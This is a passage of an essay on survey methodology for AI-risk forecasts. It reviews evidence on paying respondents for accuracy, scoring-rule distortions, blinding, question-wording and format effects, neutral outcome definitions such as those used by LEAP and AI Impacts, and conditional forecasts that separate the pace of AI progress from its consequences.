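Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013) ran two experiments for *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*. In 2008, 419 Democrats and Republicans answered factual questions online, with 20 seconds for each. About half, chosen at random, earned an entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate for each correct answer, and each entry was worth roughly 17 cents. The researchers scored answers from 0 (most favourable to Republicans) to 1 (most favourable to Democrats). The parties' average answers were 0.118 apart without payment and 0.053 apart with it, so payment reduced the gap by 55%.

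The 2012 experiment recruited 795 partisans from the online labour market Mechanical Turk and offered some of them between 10 cents and $1 for each correct answer. Payment reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by 60% on average, and by 80% among people who could earn $1. Another paid group could also answer "don't know" for a fifth to a third of the payment for a correct answer. Nearly half of this group's answers were "don't know", and its gap was 80% smaller than the unpaid group's. Part of that reduction comes from the scoring, which put Democrats and Republicans who said "don't know" at the same point on the scale. Still, people who chose "don't know" gave up both a chance to support their party and a chance of a larger payment.

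Bullock and colleagues use a simple model to explain why payment may leave part of a gap in place. Take a Democrat choosing between an answer that flatters her party and one that doesn't. Let p be her credence that the flattering answer is correct, c the pleasure she gets from supporting her party, and I the payment for a correct answer. Both c and I are measured against the satisfaction of telling the truth, which counts as 1. She gives the flattering answer if

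c ≥ (1 + I)(1 − 2p)

If a Democrat with c = 0.8 thinks the flattering answer has a 20% chance of being right, the threshold is 0.6 without payment, so she supports her party. A payment of I = 1 doubles the threshold to 1.2, so she answers honestly. But if p is 50%, the threshold is 0 however large the payment, and she has no reason to stop cheering because she has no better answer to give. A gap that survives payment could therefore come from different beliefs, from ignorance, or from people who enjoy cheering too much for the payment to change their answers.

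Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, found a similar effect in two nationally representative surveys, with 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. They asked about economic facts such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. They measured bias as the percentage of answers that were wrong in a way that flattered the respondent's party, minus the percentage wrong in the other direction. Payments of $1 or $2 per correct answer nearly halved this bias, from 11.5 points to 6.1.

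In 2008, some participants also received no money, only a message explaining that accurate answers were important to the research. Bias fell from 9.9 points to 3.4, about as far as it fell with payment. This doesn't seem to work everywhere. Bullock and Lenz (2019), in *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, report that Bullock's team and the political scientist Adam Berinsky found no clear effect from similar appeals. People who run AI surveys therefore may not get most of the benefit of payment from a message alone.

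Prior and colleagues found that among people who received neither money nor an appeal, those who knew more about politics were more biased. The pattern disappeared when people had an incentive to be accurate. This is a reason not to assume that AI experts' greater knowledge makes their answers less slanted than the public's.

### What payment changes

People who sincerely hold the beliefs they state have little reason to change their answers for a few cents. So when payment narrows a gap between people's answers, part of that gap probably came from people misreporting their beliefs, and the rest may reflect real differences in belief.

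Bullock and Lenz note that someone asked about unemployment under a president they dislike may have no figure in mind. The person may search their memory, recall mostly bad news, and sincerely report a high number. Bullock and Lenz call this congenial inference, and distinguish it from cheerleading, in which people knowingly give a false answer. Payment may lead people to search their memory more fairly, which would change the belief they form as well as the answer they give. Paying for accuracy reduces both congenial inference and cheerleading, so researchers can't use these experiments to tell the two apart.

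If cheerleaders know the truth and hide it, payment should also make answers more accurate. The evidence is mixed. Prior and colleagues found a clear improvement in 2004 but not in 2008.

Other designs come closer to isolating cheerleading. Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people unlabeled photographs of the crowds at the Obama and Trump inaugurations and asked which had more people. Fifteen percent of Trump voters picked the wrong one, compared with 2% of Clinton voters. Respondents could see both photographs and didn't have to rely on memory, so Bullock and Lenz attribute the difference to cheerleading.

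Forecasts about AI probably involve a good deal of congenial inference. Few people already have a probability in mind that AI will cause a million deaths by 2050, so most have to form one from whatever reasons come to mind when asked. Payment might improve that process, so if it brought two camps' forecasts closer together, a researcher could not conclude that either camp had been lying.

### Smaller effects, and a larger one

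Later experiments on heated controversies mostly found that payment had less effect. In *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior* (Peterson and Iyengar, 2021), participants could choose a news article to read before answering each question, on topics including illegal voting and gun sales. According to Dolan (2020), in *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading*, 2,700 people chose among five articles, including one from a left-leaning source and one from a right-leaning source. Peterson and Iyengar concluded that cheerleading widens factual divides "only modestly". Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn’t Cheap*, put the reduction in these divides under payment at one third.

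Payment had no effect on which articles people chose. People who stood to earn money by being right still chose partisan sources, which suggests that they trusted those sources. Among 855 participants who let the researchers track their web browsing, the choices in the experiment also matched the slant of their ordinary reading, and a payment at the time of the survey can't undo years of one-sided reading.

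*Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment* describes a similar experiment on COVID-19, with 1,447 partisans in July 2020. Without payment, the parties differed by an average of 29 percentage points in how often they answered correctly. Paying 25 cents per correct answer raised the share of correct answers by 1 point, which could be chance, and paying $1 raised it by 3. A non-monetary reward has also had little effect. As Bullock and Lenz recount, Berinsky let some people finish a survey five minutes early if they rejected the rumour that Barack Obama is a Muslim. Forty-two percent of Republicans offered this reward endorsed the rumour, compared with 44% of those not offered it.

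The topic may explain part of the difference between these results and the earlier ones. Malka and Adelman, in *Expressive Survey Responding*, argue that there is limited evidence of insincere answers on divisive matters. But the COVID-19 survey also asked about unemployment, one of the topics in the earlier experiments, and payment had only modest effects on that group of questions too. Reading an article first may also matter, because people then have less need to guess.

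Two experiments on paying for forecasts instead of known facts had conflicting results. In one, described in PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, a researcher named Graham paid people for accurate answers about economic outcomes that nobody yet knew. He found no evidence that partisans were exaggerating.

Rholes and Wabitsch found that paying for accuracy reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' inflation forecasts by about 70%. They asked Americans to forecast inflation over the next year, surveying 1,000 people before the 2024 presidential election and 1,017 after the inauguration, about half of whom had taken part before. A year later, some participants received a fixed $4 and the others received up to $10, depending on accuracy. Without accuracy payments, Democrats' average forecast rose from 1.72% to 11.62% as the presidency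 passed to the Republicans, while Republicans' average fell from 6.02% to −2.12%.

The share of the gap between groups' answers that payment removes therefore ranges from almost nothing to about 80%, depending on the question and setting. Researchers can't apply a figure from American politics to AI. To measure the effect for AI, they would have to pay a random half of the skeptics and a random half of the concerned experts for accurate forecasts of near-term events, then compare the gap between the paid halves with the gap between the unpaid halves.

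### When explaining the payment makes answers worse

In theory, paying in lottery tickets makes an honest report the best one even for people who dislike risk. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people paid this way report honestly. They told undergraduates in Pittsburgh the probability that a computer would select a red urn instead of a blue one, then asked them to report the chance that it had selected red. An honest student would repeat the number, so the researchers could recognise a false report.

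Each report earned a chance to win $8. The table gives those chances for a student who knows that red has an 80% probability.

| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The honest report gives the best overall chance of winning, but saying 70% instead lowers that chance by only one percentage point. It also raises the chance of winning if the urn is blue from 36% to 51%. Many students who saw figures like these moved their reports towards 50%. In an earlier version of the work, *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), error rates exceeded 40%, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth.

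Students who didn't see the numbers gave far fewer false reports, and their errors didn't lean in any direction, which rules out a simple misunderstanding of the task. Another group began without the numbers and learned them gradually from feedback after each round. Their reports were at first as honest as the uninformed students' but became as inaccurate as the informed students'. Danz and colleagues also gave one group a calculator for working out the overall chance of winning. It stopped the drift towards 50%, but false reports remained common.

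The distortion was large enough to hide a real difference between groups. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment in which men had been more overconfident than women and more willing to enter a competition. They again found the difference in confidence when participants didn't see the payment figures, and it helped explain who competed, but it disappeared when participants saw the figures.

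A tournament on AI could understate disagreement in the same way. Under this rule, a skeptic who believes the probability is 1% but reports 11% lowers her overall chance of winning by one percentage point and raises her chance of winning if the event happens from 2% to 21%. If concerned experts with high probabilities also reported numbers closer to the middle, the two camps would seem to disagree less than they do, which lottery tickets were supposed to prevent.

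The problem affects more than one rule. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) review such tests in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and conclude that the most popular ways of paying for beliefs discourage truthful reports. An organiser could leave out the table and tell forecasters that honesty pays best, but then they would have to trust the organiser. Superforecasters, who have years of practice with scores, may respond differently from undergraduates.

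Karger and colleagues also tested reciprocal scoring experimentally. In one study, which used questions whose answers later became known, forecasters rewarded for predicting another group's answers were about as accurate as forecasters rewarded for predicting the events. In a second study, two separate teams estimated how many lives various COVID-19 policies would save, which nobody could check directly, and reached similar answers. The accuracy result is more informative, since two teams with the same bias would also agree, but it covers only ordinary questions whose answers can be checked.

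### Hiding names, answers, groups and purposes

Blinding removes some of the reasons for giving a dishonest number, and it can take several forms:

- Hiding names lets people answer without worrying about how colleagues, employers or the public will react.
- Hiding other people's answers prevents forecasters from following the majority or a famous expert.
- Hiding group membership prevents readers from judging an argument by whether a skeptic or a concerned expert made it. A questionnaire can also avoid reminding respondents which side they are on.
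- Hiding the purpose of a question makes it harder for respondents to work out which answer would help their cause.

In Delphi panels, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer separately and anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers, and then revise their own. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed experiments on the method. Delphi panels were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. That is good evidence for the whole procedure but weaker evidence for anonymity, because the panels also differ from discussion groups by using several rounds and controlled feedback. After the first round, panel members can also drift towards the majority view because they have seen it.

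In *Blind analysis* (2015), the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter recommend that scientists hide their results from themselves until they have finished choosing their methods and looking for errors. To do this, a computer adds a secret number to the data or shuffles the labels. Otherwise, scientists might check an unwelcome result more carefully than a welcome one, and stop correcting mistakes once the answer looked right. Particle physicists and cosmologists use the technique, although the case for it rests more on how the bias works than on randomised comparisons.

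Blind analysis could also be used in estimating AI risk. It would prevent the mistake of multiplying the probabilities of six steps, disliking the total and going back to adjust them. The forecaster would commit to a probability for each step before anyone calculates the product.

Experimenters have tested anonymity more directly with list experiments. They give people a list of statements and ask how many they believe, but not which ones, so even the researcher doesn't learn what any individual believes. A randomly chosen half see one extra statement, and the difference between the two halves' average counts gives the share of people who believe it. Bullock and Lenz report that in Berinsky's version, 37% of Republicans believed that Obama was a Muslim, compared with 44% when asked directly. An unpublished experiment by Brendan Nyhan found no sign of cheerleading on the same rumour. Near-total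 anonymity changed the answers a little at most, although list experiments often involve too few people to detect modest effects.

Prior and colleagues tested the effect of reminding people which side they were on by mentioning President Bush in the questions shown to half of their 2008 respondents. The other half saw the same questions without his name. Naming him seemed to increase bias slightly, and the benefit of money and appeals was about half as large when his name appeared. The second difference could easily be chance, but both suggest that researchers should leave party cues out of factual questions. In a survey about AI, phrases such as "AI safety" or "AI doomers" could act as similar cues.

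AI forecasting exercises already use some forms of blinding. Participants in the XPT made their forecasts before seeing anyone else's. Grace and colleagues limited what their invitations revealed about the survey's content, so that researchers with strong views on AI risk would be no more likely than others to respond. LEAP publishes its experts' forecasts by group instead of by name, although the organisers know who gave each forecast and plan to identify the most accurate people.

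No published exercise appears to have randomly assigned AI forecasters to blinded and unblinded conditions, so nobody knows how much any form of blinding changes forecasts about AI.

### Anonymous panels and public predictions

The closest thing to a test is a comparison between LEAP's experts and the leaders of AI companies. LEAP's experts include computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and AI industry staff. The Forecasting Research Institute compared these groups' forecasts and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%. At the 5% threshold it used, chance alone would produce about 20. Industry staff, who answered without their names attached, gave forecasts much like those of economists.

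Company leaders have publicly predicted much faster change than LEAP's median expert, who expected white-collar employment in the United States to be 2% higher in 2030. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. That May he said AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In August 2025 Elon Musk endorsed a prediction that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030.

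Exaggerating for investors is only one possible reason why AI company leaders publicly forecast faster progress than people in the industry do anonymously. Selection could produce the same difference, because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to found an AI company. Reporters are also more likely to repeat a leader's boldest sentence than a cautious one. Leaders see unreleased systems, too, so their faster forecasts may reflect better information. Speaking publicly could also push a forecast in the other direction, since a leader who wants to reassure regulators has a motive to sound less dramatic.

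The LEAP industry group is also a poor match for these leaders. Only 20 of its 76 members worked for one of five leading AI companies, so the group's median might have barely moved even if those 20 had expected much faster progress than everyone else. A real test would ask leaders and staff at the same companies identical questions, and randomly choose whose answers would appear under their names.

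### One question, 5% or 1 in 15 million

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute published a result that is a problem for all these methods. When members of the public gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%, or 1 in 20. When the institute instead asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The question covered extinction from any cause, not only AI.

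The two answers differ by a factor of 750,000, and values could hardly explain the change, since neither version of the question uses value-laden words. People who think in whole percentages have no option between 0% and 1%, so someone who considers extinction very unlikely may say 1% or 5%. Examples of rare events bring tiny numbers to mind, and may also lead people to think the questioner wants a tiny number. Since the format and the examples changed together, it is unclear from the result which mattered more.

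Policy conclusions would depend heavily on the question format. With a world population of 8 billion, a 5% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 400 million lives, while a 1 in 15 million chance means an expected loss of about 530. Two surveys could give a government these two figures even if their respondents had the same beliefs and values.

The methods in this field assume that a person has a credence and that something is hiding or distorting it. Many members of the public may have no numerical credence for extinction, only a feeling that it is very unlikely, which they turn into a number using whatever scale the questioner supplies. Their answers would still depend on the scale even if the influence of values were removed.

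Paying forecasters for accuracy wouldn't help much, even for a rare disaster they would survive. Under the quadratic rule with a top reward of $100, someone who believes the probability is 1 in 15 million but reports 5% loses about 25 cents. The logarithmic rule penalizes large relative errors more, but no reward can elicit a belief that distinguishes 1 in 20 from 1 in 15 million unless the forecaster already has one.

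The effect of question format may be much weaker for more likely events, because most people know that 25% and "1 in 4" are the same. It may also be weaker for superforecasters and others who work with small probabilities. For rare events, a researcher comparing two camps should at least give both the same format, since a gap between 0.1% and 3% is small compared with the change the institute produced in the general public's answers. It would be better to ask each person in both formats, show them any contradiction, and let them revise their answers. Someone who still can't choose between 1 in 20 and 1 in 15 million doesn't have a probability estimate precise enough to separate from their values.

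## Surveys with neutral and value-laden outcome wording

The drop from 5% to 1 in 15 million was on a question about human extinction, an outcome that hardly anyone could misunderstand. Many outcomes in AI surveys are less clear. When a question uses words such as "catastrophe" or "extremely bad", people with the same expectations can give different probabilities, as Ruth and Omar did.

### How to write a neutral definition

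A neutral outcome definition replaces such words with observable facts. To turn "AI causes a catastrophe" into one, a question writer has to supply five things:

- an observable quantity, such as deaths or dollars of damage
- a threshold, such as 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, which today would be about 800 million
- a date, such as the end of 2100
- a rule for causation, which settles how large a part AI must play before the deaths count
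- a judge, which may be a published statistic, a named organisation or a panel

The causation rule is usually the hardest to write. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to AI systems killing that many people directly, and another 3% to a war with the same death toll that starts because an AI system misreads a radar signal. Her answer is 4% if such wars count and 1% if they don't. Samotsvety (2024), a group of experienced forecasters, had this problem when estimating several threats side by side. According to one comment on the estimates, it was unclear whether wars caused by AI belonged in the AI category.

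In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), some LEAP forecasters thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to global catastrophe that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it, while others saw large risks from routes that don't depend on AI. Part of this disagreement is about the world, but part may be about how much AI must contribute to a catastrophe to count as its cause. A written rule for attributing catastrophes to AI can remove the second part.

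A precise definition sometimes excludes events that people would ordinarily count. LEAP asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Many people would call that a restriction, but Anthropic had already released the models, so the suspension didn't count as restricting an initial release.

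Where no statistic exists, a panel can act as judge. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a question on whether more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. Under the written criteria, the system must be on sale, beat 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. This is intersubjective resolution, but the panelists have less to decide than if they voted on "general intelligence" without criteria.

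### Definitions in use

The table compares definitions from the AI Impacts survey, the XPT, the 2023 collaboration between skeptics and concerned experts, LEAP, and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI.

| Source | Outcome | Words that still need a value judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, overall effect of AI | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | "extremely bad" |
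| Grace and colleagues, extinction wordings | Human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | "similarly", "severe" |
| XPT, catastrophe | More than 10% of humans die within five years | none |
| XPT, extinction | Humanity dies out or falls below 5,000 people | none |
| 2023 collaboration, "unrecoverable collapse" | For at least a million years, a world economy below $1 trillion a year or a population below one million | none |
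| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP catastrophe | Over 10% of those alive when a five-year period begins are dead when it ends | none |
| Carlsmith, "existential catastrophe" | An event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to civilisation | "drastically", "value" |

An outcome described without value-laden words can still be impossible to check, such as a collapse lasting a million years, which nobody alive today could confirm. The AI Impacts extinction wording is only partly neutral, because extinction is a factual matter but respondents have to judge for themselves which losses of power are "severe".

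Joining several outcomes with "or" can also hide which outcome respondents had in mind. Researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They defined a catastrophic outcome as more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights (University of Queensland, 2026). The financial threshold is by far the easiest to reach. Cybercrime victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, and five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion without any deaths, although only losses caused by AI would count. An expert could therefore have given a high probability while thinking mainly of fraud. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) nevertheless summarized the findings as a 20% chance, within five years, of dangerous AI weapons capabilities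 or of mass harm "that could kill millions".

Some surveys ask for agreement instead of a probability, which makes respondents' probabilities and values even harder to separate. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 36% of 327 language-processing researchers agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. One respondent may call a 1% chance plausible while another requires 20%, and each has to decide what would be as bad as a nuclear war.

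### Four wordings in the AI Impacts survey

The AI Impacts survey gives the best evidence on how AI researchers respond to different wordings. In October 2023 the organisers emailed people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before and offered them $50 to take part. The emails reached about 18,500 working addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. People worried about AI may have been more likely to respond, but that probably doesn't explain the results. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that respondents who had thought little about the social effects of very capable machines gave the same median chance of extinction or disempowerment as everyone else, 5%.

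In one set of questions, the organisers asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years, but not how likely each scenario was. The spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Concern in this sense is close to expected loss. Grace and colleagues point out that respondents could be concerned about a scenario because it was likely, disastrous, or both, and that their results can't separate likelihood from severity.

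The organisers asked for probabilities of the worst outcomes. They asked every respondent to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also received one of three questions about extinction or disempowerment, chosen at random. The sample sizes, medians and means below are from the preprint by Grace and colleagues.

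| Wording | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

AI Impacts added the first two extinction wordings in 2022 to find out whether "extremely bad" covered many outcomes milder than extinction. Their medians were close to the median for "extremely bad", and *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* suggests that much of the "extremely bad" category refers to extinction or something like it. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because 5% is a round number that people may choose to express a small but real chance. The means are further apart than the medians.

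The most value-laden wording produced the lowest mean, the opposite of what one would expect if words like "bad" inflated estimates. But respondents who assigned more probability to "extremely bad" had to assign less to the other four outcomes, while the extinction questions had no such limit. Some respondents may also think that humans could lose power without the outcome being extremely bad. The survey can't show how much each of these factors mattered, so it doesn't test the effect of moral language.

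The second and third rows give clearer evidence of a wording effect, because the third outcome is a specific case of the second. If humans go extinct because they fail to control advanced AI, then advances in AI have caused human extinction. The third row should therefore be no higher than the second, but its mean is 3.2 percentage points higher and its median is twice as large. Chance alone would produce a gap that size between the means less than 1% of the time, and the 2022 survey found a gap in the same direction (20.5% against 15.7%). Naming a way for the disaster to happen may have made it easier to imagine. Adding a 100-year limit lowered the mean by less than two percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

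These comparisons are informative because the organisers assigned the wordings at random. Comparing separate surveys is much less reliable. For example, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% from a Harvard audience that answered an adapted version of the second wording, compared with the researchers' 16.2%. The study lists several possible reasons for the difference, including a self-selected audience, an added phrase about AI development going "unimpeded", multiple-choice answers and more than two years of AI progress. No one can tell from the two figures how much the wording contributed.

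### A 69-year gap between two similar questions

The survey's largest wording effect was on forecasts of automation, a subject that involves no disaster. The organisers asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and that forecast reached 50% in 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it is 69 years later.

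The gap also appeared in the 2016 survey, where the dates were 2061 and 2138. Scott Alexander, discussing that survey in *Through a Glass Darkly*, thinks most respondents had no settled view and formed one on the spot, which is when small changes in wording matter most. He compares this to a 2010 poll in which more people supported the right of "gays" to serve in the military than the right of "homosexuals".

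Neither automation question contains a word like "good" or "bad", so the gap gives a rough idea of how far wording can move forecasts without moral language. But the questions also differed in other ways. Grace and colleagues told only the respondents asked about tasks to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering, respondents asked about occupations gave automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. Researchers might also dislike the idea of losing an occupation more than the idea of a machine doing tasks, but that dislike seems unlikely to account for a 69-year gap.

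The estimates also depended on whether respondents gave a probability or a year. Those who gave the probability that machines would do every task by a given year implied a 50% chance after 34 years, while those who gave the year for a given probability implied 17 years.

If a survey gets different answers for "catastrophe" and "a million deaths", researchers therefore can't attribute the whole difference to values. A better design would give a third random group another neutral wording of the same event, such as "the deaths of at least 1,000,000 people". If the two neutral versions differed by three points and the loaded version differed from both by at least ten, values would be a plausible explanation for some of the difference. If the loaded version differed from the others by only about three points, values wouldn't be needed to explain it.

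### LEAP's questions about size and goodness

LEAP's organisers set out to ask questions with measurable answers. They recruited experts policymakers would be likely to consult, and 339 completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also took part. Each monthly survey has five or six forecasting questions, with background data and the rules for settling them. Respondents explain their answers in writing. Experts who complete a full year of surveys earn $2,000, and the organisers also award prizes for accuracy on forecasts they can score.

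*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that 28% of the experts who answered the first survey had ties to Effective Altruism, a charitable movement in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of the top AI labs made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. The organisers reweighted the groups to correct for these differences, and the main results barely changed. Weighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded, such as one economist being more worried about AI than another with the same background.

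The organisers also recognised that respondents might use a survey to express preferences instead of beliefs. They noted that Pew Research Center (2025) asked Americans and AI experts whether AI would have a positive or negative effect on the country over 20 years, but didn't tie the question to a measurable outcome. Measurable outcomes aren't always enough, however, and LEAP had to drop a question about AI use in school lessons because so many people misread it.

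In its eighth survey, conducted in spring 2026, LEAP asked a question much like Pew's about AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years. It also asked how important AI will be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by how much they change society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The averages in the last column are for people who had also answered the question in 2025.

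| Group | Expect a somewhat or very positive effect on the US | Average expected level on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 57.5% | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 69.8% | 7.89 |
| Public | 42.0% | 7.25 |

The groups rank differently on the two questions. Superforecasters expect slightly less change than experts do, but more of them expect the change to be good. The public expects the least change and is also the least positive about it, so its pessimism doesn't seem to come from expecting more change.

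The first column can't show why the groups differ. Two people who both expect AI to replace half of all office jobs and double national income may answer differently because one cares more about income and the other about work. The scale question avoids this problem because respondents can answer it without deciding whether the change is welcome. A technology that caused a terrible war could rank as high as one that cured most diseases. The question still isn't fully objective, since no instrument can measure whether AI has mattered as much as electricity.

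Answers to narrower questions suggest where some of the difference in optimism comes from. The Forecasting Research Institute found that 72.7% of experts expected AI to make people better at solving problems, compared with 48.6% of the public. But similar shares of experts (68.4%) and the public (66.7%) expected people to get worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 50.9% of superforecasters. Experts are therefore not more optimistic than the public about everything. Respondents still had to decide what counts as "better" or "meaningful", so some of these differences could also reflect different values.

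### What neutral definitions leave out

Counting deaths leaves out much of what people fear from AI. If AI systems took over but kept the population alive, healthy and rich, the takeover would not meet any death threshold. It would also fall outside the 2023 collaboration's definition of collapse, for the same reason that Cotton-Barratt and Ord's totalitarian regime does. For people who consider permanent loss of control one of the worst possible outcomes, a survey with only these questions would omit a large part of the risk.

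The organisers of the collaboration knew about this gap. Jhrosenberg, a member of the team, explains in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies* that they first wanted a broader definition, closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's, which includes an unrecoverable dystopia and the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. After interviewing experts, they couldn't find satisfactory criteria for deciding whether either had happened. In the same exchange, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested wording for an AI takeover that would cover control by AIs nobody had intended as humanity's successors, and by intended successors that were "importantly misaligned". That covers more of what he worries about, but respondents would again have to make a value judgment, this time about which misalignments are important.

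Some losses of this kind can be measured neutrally. The same collaboration's question about AI displacing humans as the main force in the world describes a loss of control without calling it bad. LEAP asked how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index will class as authoritarian in 2040. Two of them, China and Russia, are classed that way now. The index depends on its compilers' judgments about what democracy requires, but those judgments are public and the same for every forecaster.

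Choosing a threshold is also a value judgment. The MIT and Queensland study counts either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, which equates to $100,000 per death. LEAP's question about a smaller "harm event" pairs the same $100 billion with 50 deaths, or $2 billion per death. The designers probably didn't mean either figure as the price of a life, and they may have chosen the numbers because such events would be easy to notice. But the ratios differ by a factor of 20,000, and no fact about AI could show which is right.

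The choice of threshold can also determine how alarming a survey's results sound. LEAP's median expert gave the smaller harm event a 62% chance by 2050, far above the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. A campaigner can alarm or reassure people by choosing which number to quote, even though both are honest forecasts of neutrally defined events.

Asking forecasters about several definitions side by side answers much of this objection. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths in a single event, 5% that it will cause at least a million, and 1% that it will kill more than a tenth of humanity. Subtracting each number from the one before gives 35% for a worst event with between 50 and a million deaths, 4% for one between a million and a tenth of humanity, and 1% for anything larger. Readers can attach their own values to each band. One reader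 may care almost entirely about the last 1% and another about the 35%, but both can use the same forecast.

Loss of control needs a separate question, because it can happen with or without mass deaths. If the same forecaster gives it a 6% chance, readers also need to know how much of that 6% overlaps with the 1%, or they may count the same scenarios twice.

A survey as short as LEAP's has room for only a few extra questions. Respondents who see all the definitions together may also adjust their answers to look consistent, which would hide the kind of contradiction that AI Impacts found by giving different wordings to different people. But using a single definition can give a misleading picture of how far two camps disagree. In the 2023 collaboration, the gap between skeptics and concerned experts depended on which outcome they were forecasting.

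## Conditional questions about AI progress and its effects

Two people who use the same neutral definition of a catastrophe can still disagree about its probability. One may expect AI to advance faster, or they may agree about the pace but disagree about what advanced AI would do. Researchers can tell these disagreements apart with conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another occurs.

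### Separating pace from consequences

Suppose Lena and Marcus both think that a catastrophe, defined by a number of deaths, has a 10% chance if AI progress is rapid and a 2% chance if it is slow. Lena gives rapid progress an 80% chance, and Marcus gives it 20%. By the law of total probability, each person's overall probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(rapid) × P(catastrophe if rapid) + P(slow) × P(catastrophe if slow)

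For Lena this is 80% × 10% + 20% × 2% = 8.4%. For Marcus it is 20% × 10% + 80% × 2% = 3.6%. The whole gap of 4.8 percentage points comes from their different views on the pace of progress. They already agree about how dangerous advanced AI is, so arguing about that would not help resolve the difference.

Another pair of forecasters could give the same 8.4% and 3.6% but disagree about the risk under rapid progress rather than the chance of rapid progress. Both might give rapid progress a 50% chance and put the risk under slow progress at 2%, while one puts the risk under rapid progress at 14.8% and the other at 5.2%. The overall forecasts alone would not distinguish this pair from the first.

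If two people differ on both pace and consequences, there is no single correct way to divide the gap between their forecasts, so the share attributed to pace depends on the convention chosen. Nadia, like Marcus, gives rapid progress a 20% chance, but she puts the risk at 5% under rapid progress and 1% under slow progress. Her overall figure is 1.8%, which is 6.6 points below Lena's. If Lena adopted Nadia's probability of rapid progress, Lena's figure would fall to 3.6%, closing 73% of the gap. If Nadia adopted Lena's probability instead, Nadia's figure would rise to 4.2%, closing 36% of the gap.

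Progress could take more than two forms, and surveys often use three scenarios. A group's median overall risk may also differ from the figure calculated from its other medians, even when each person's numbers are consistent. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of rapid progress at 10%, 20% and 90%, the risk under rapid progress at 30%, 1% and 10% respectively, and the risk otherwise at zero. Their overall risks are 3%, 0.2% and 9%, with a median of 3%, but multiplying the median chance of rapid progress (20%) by the median risk under it (10%) gives 2%.

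### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

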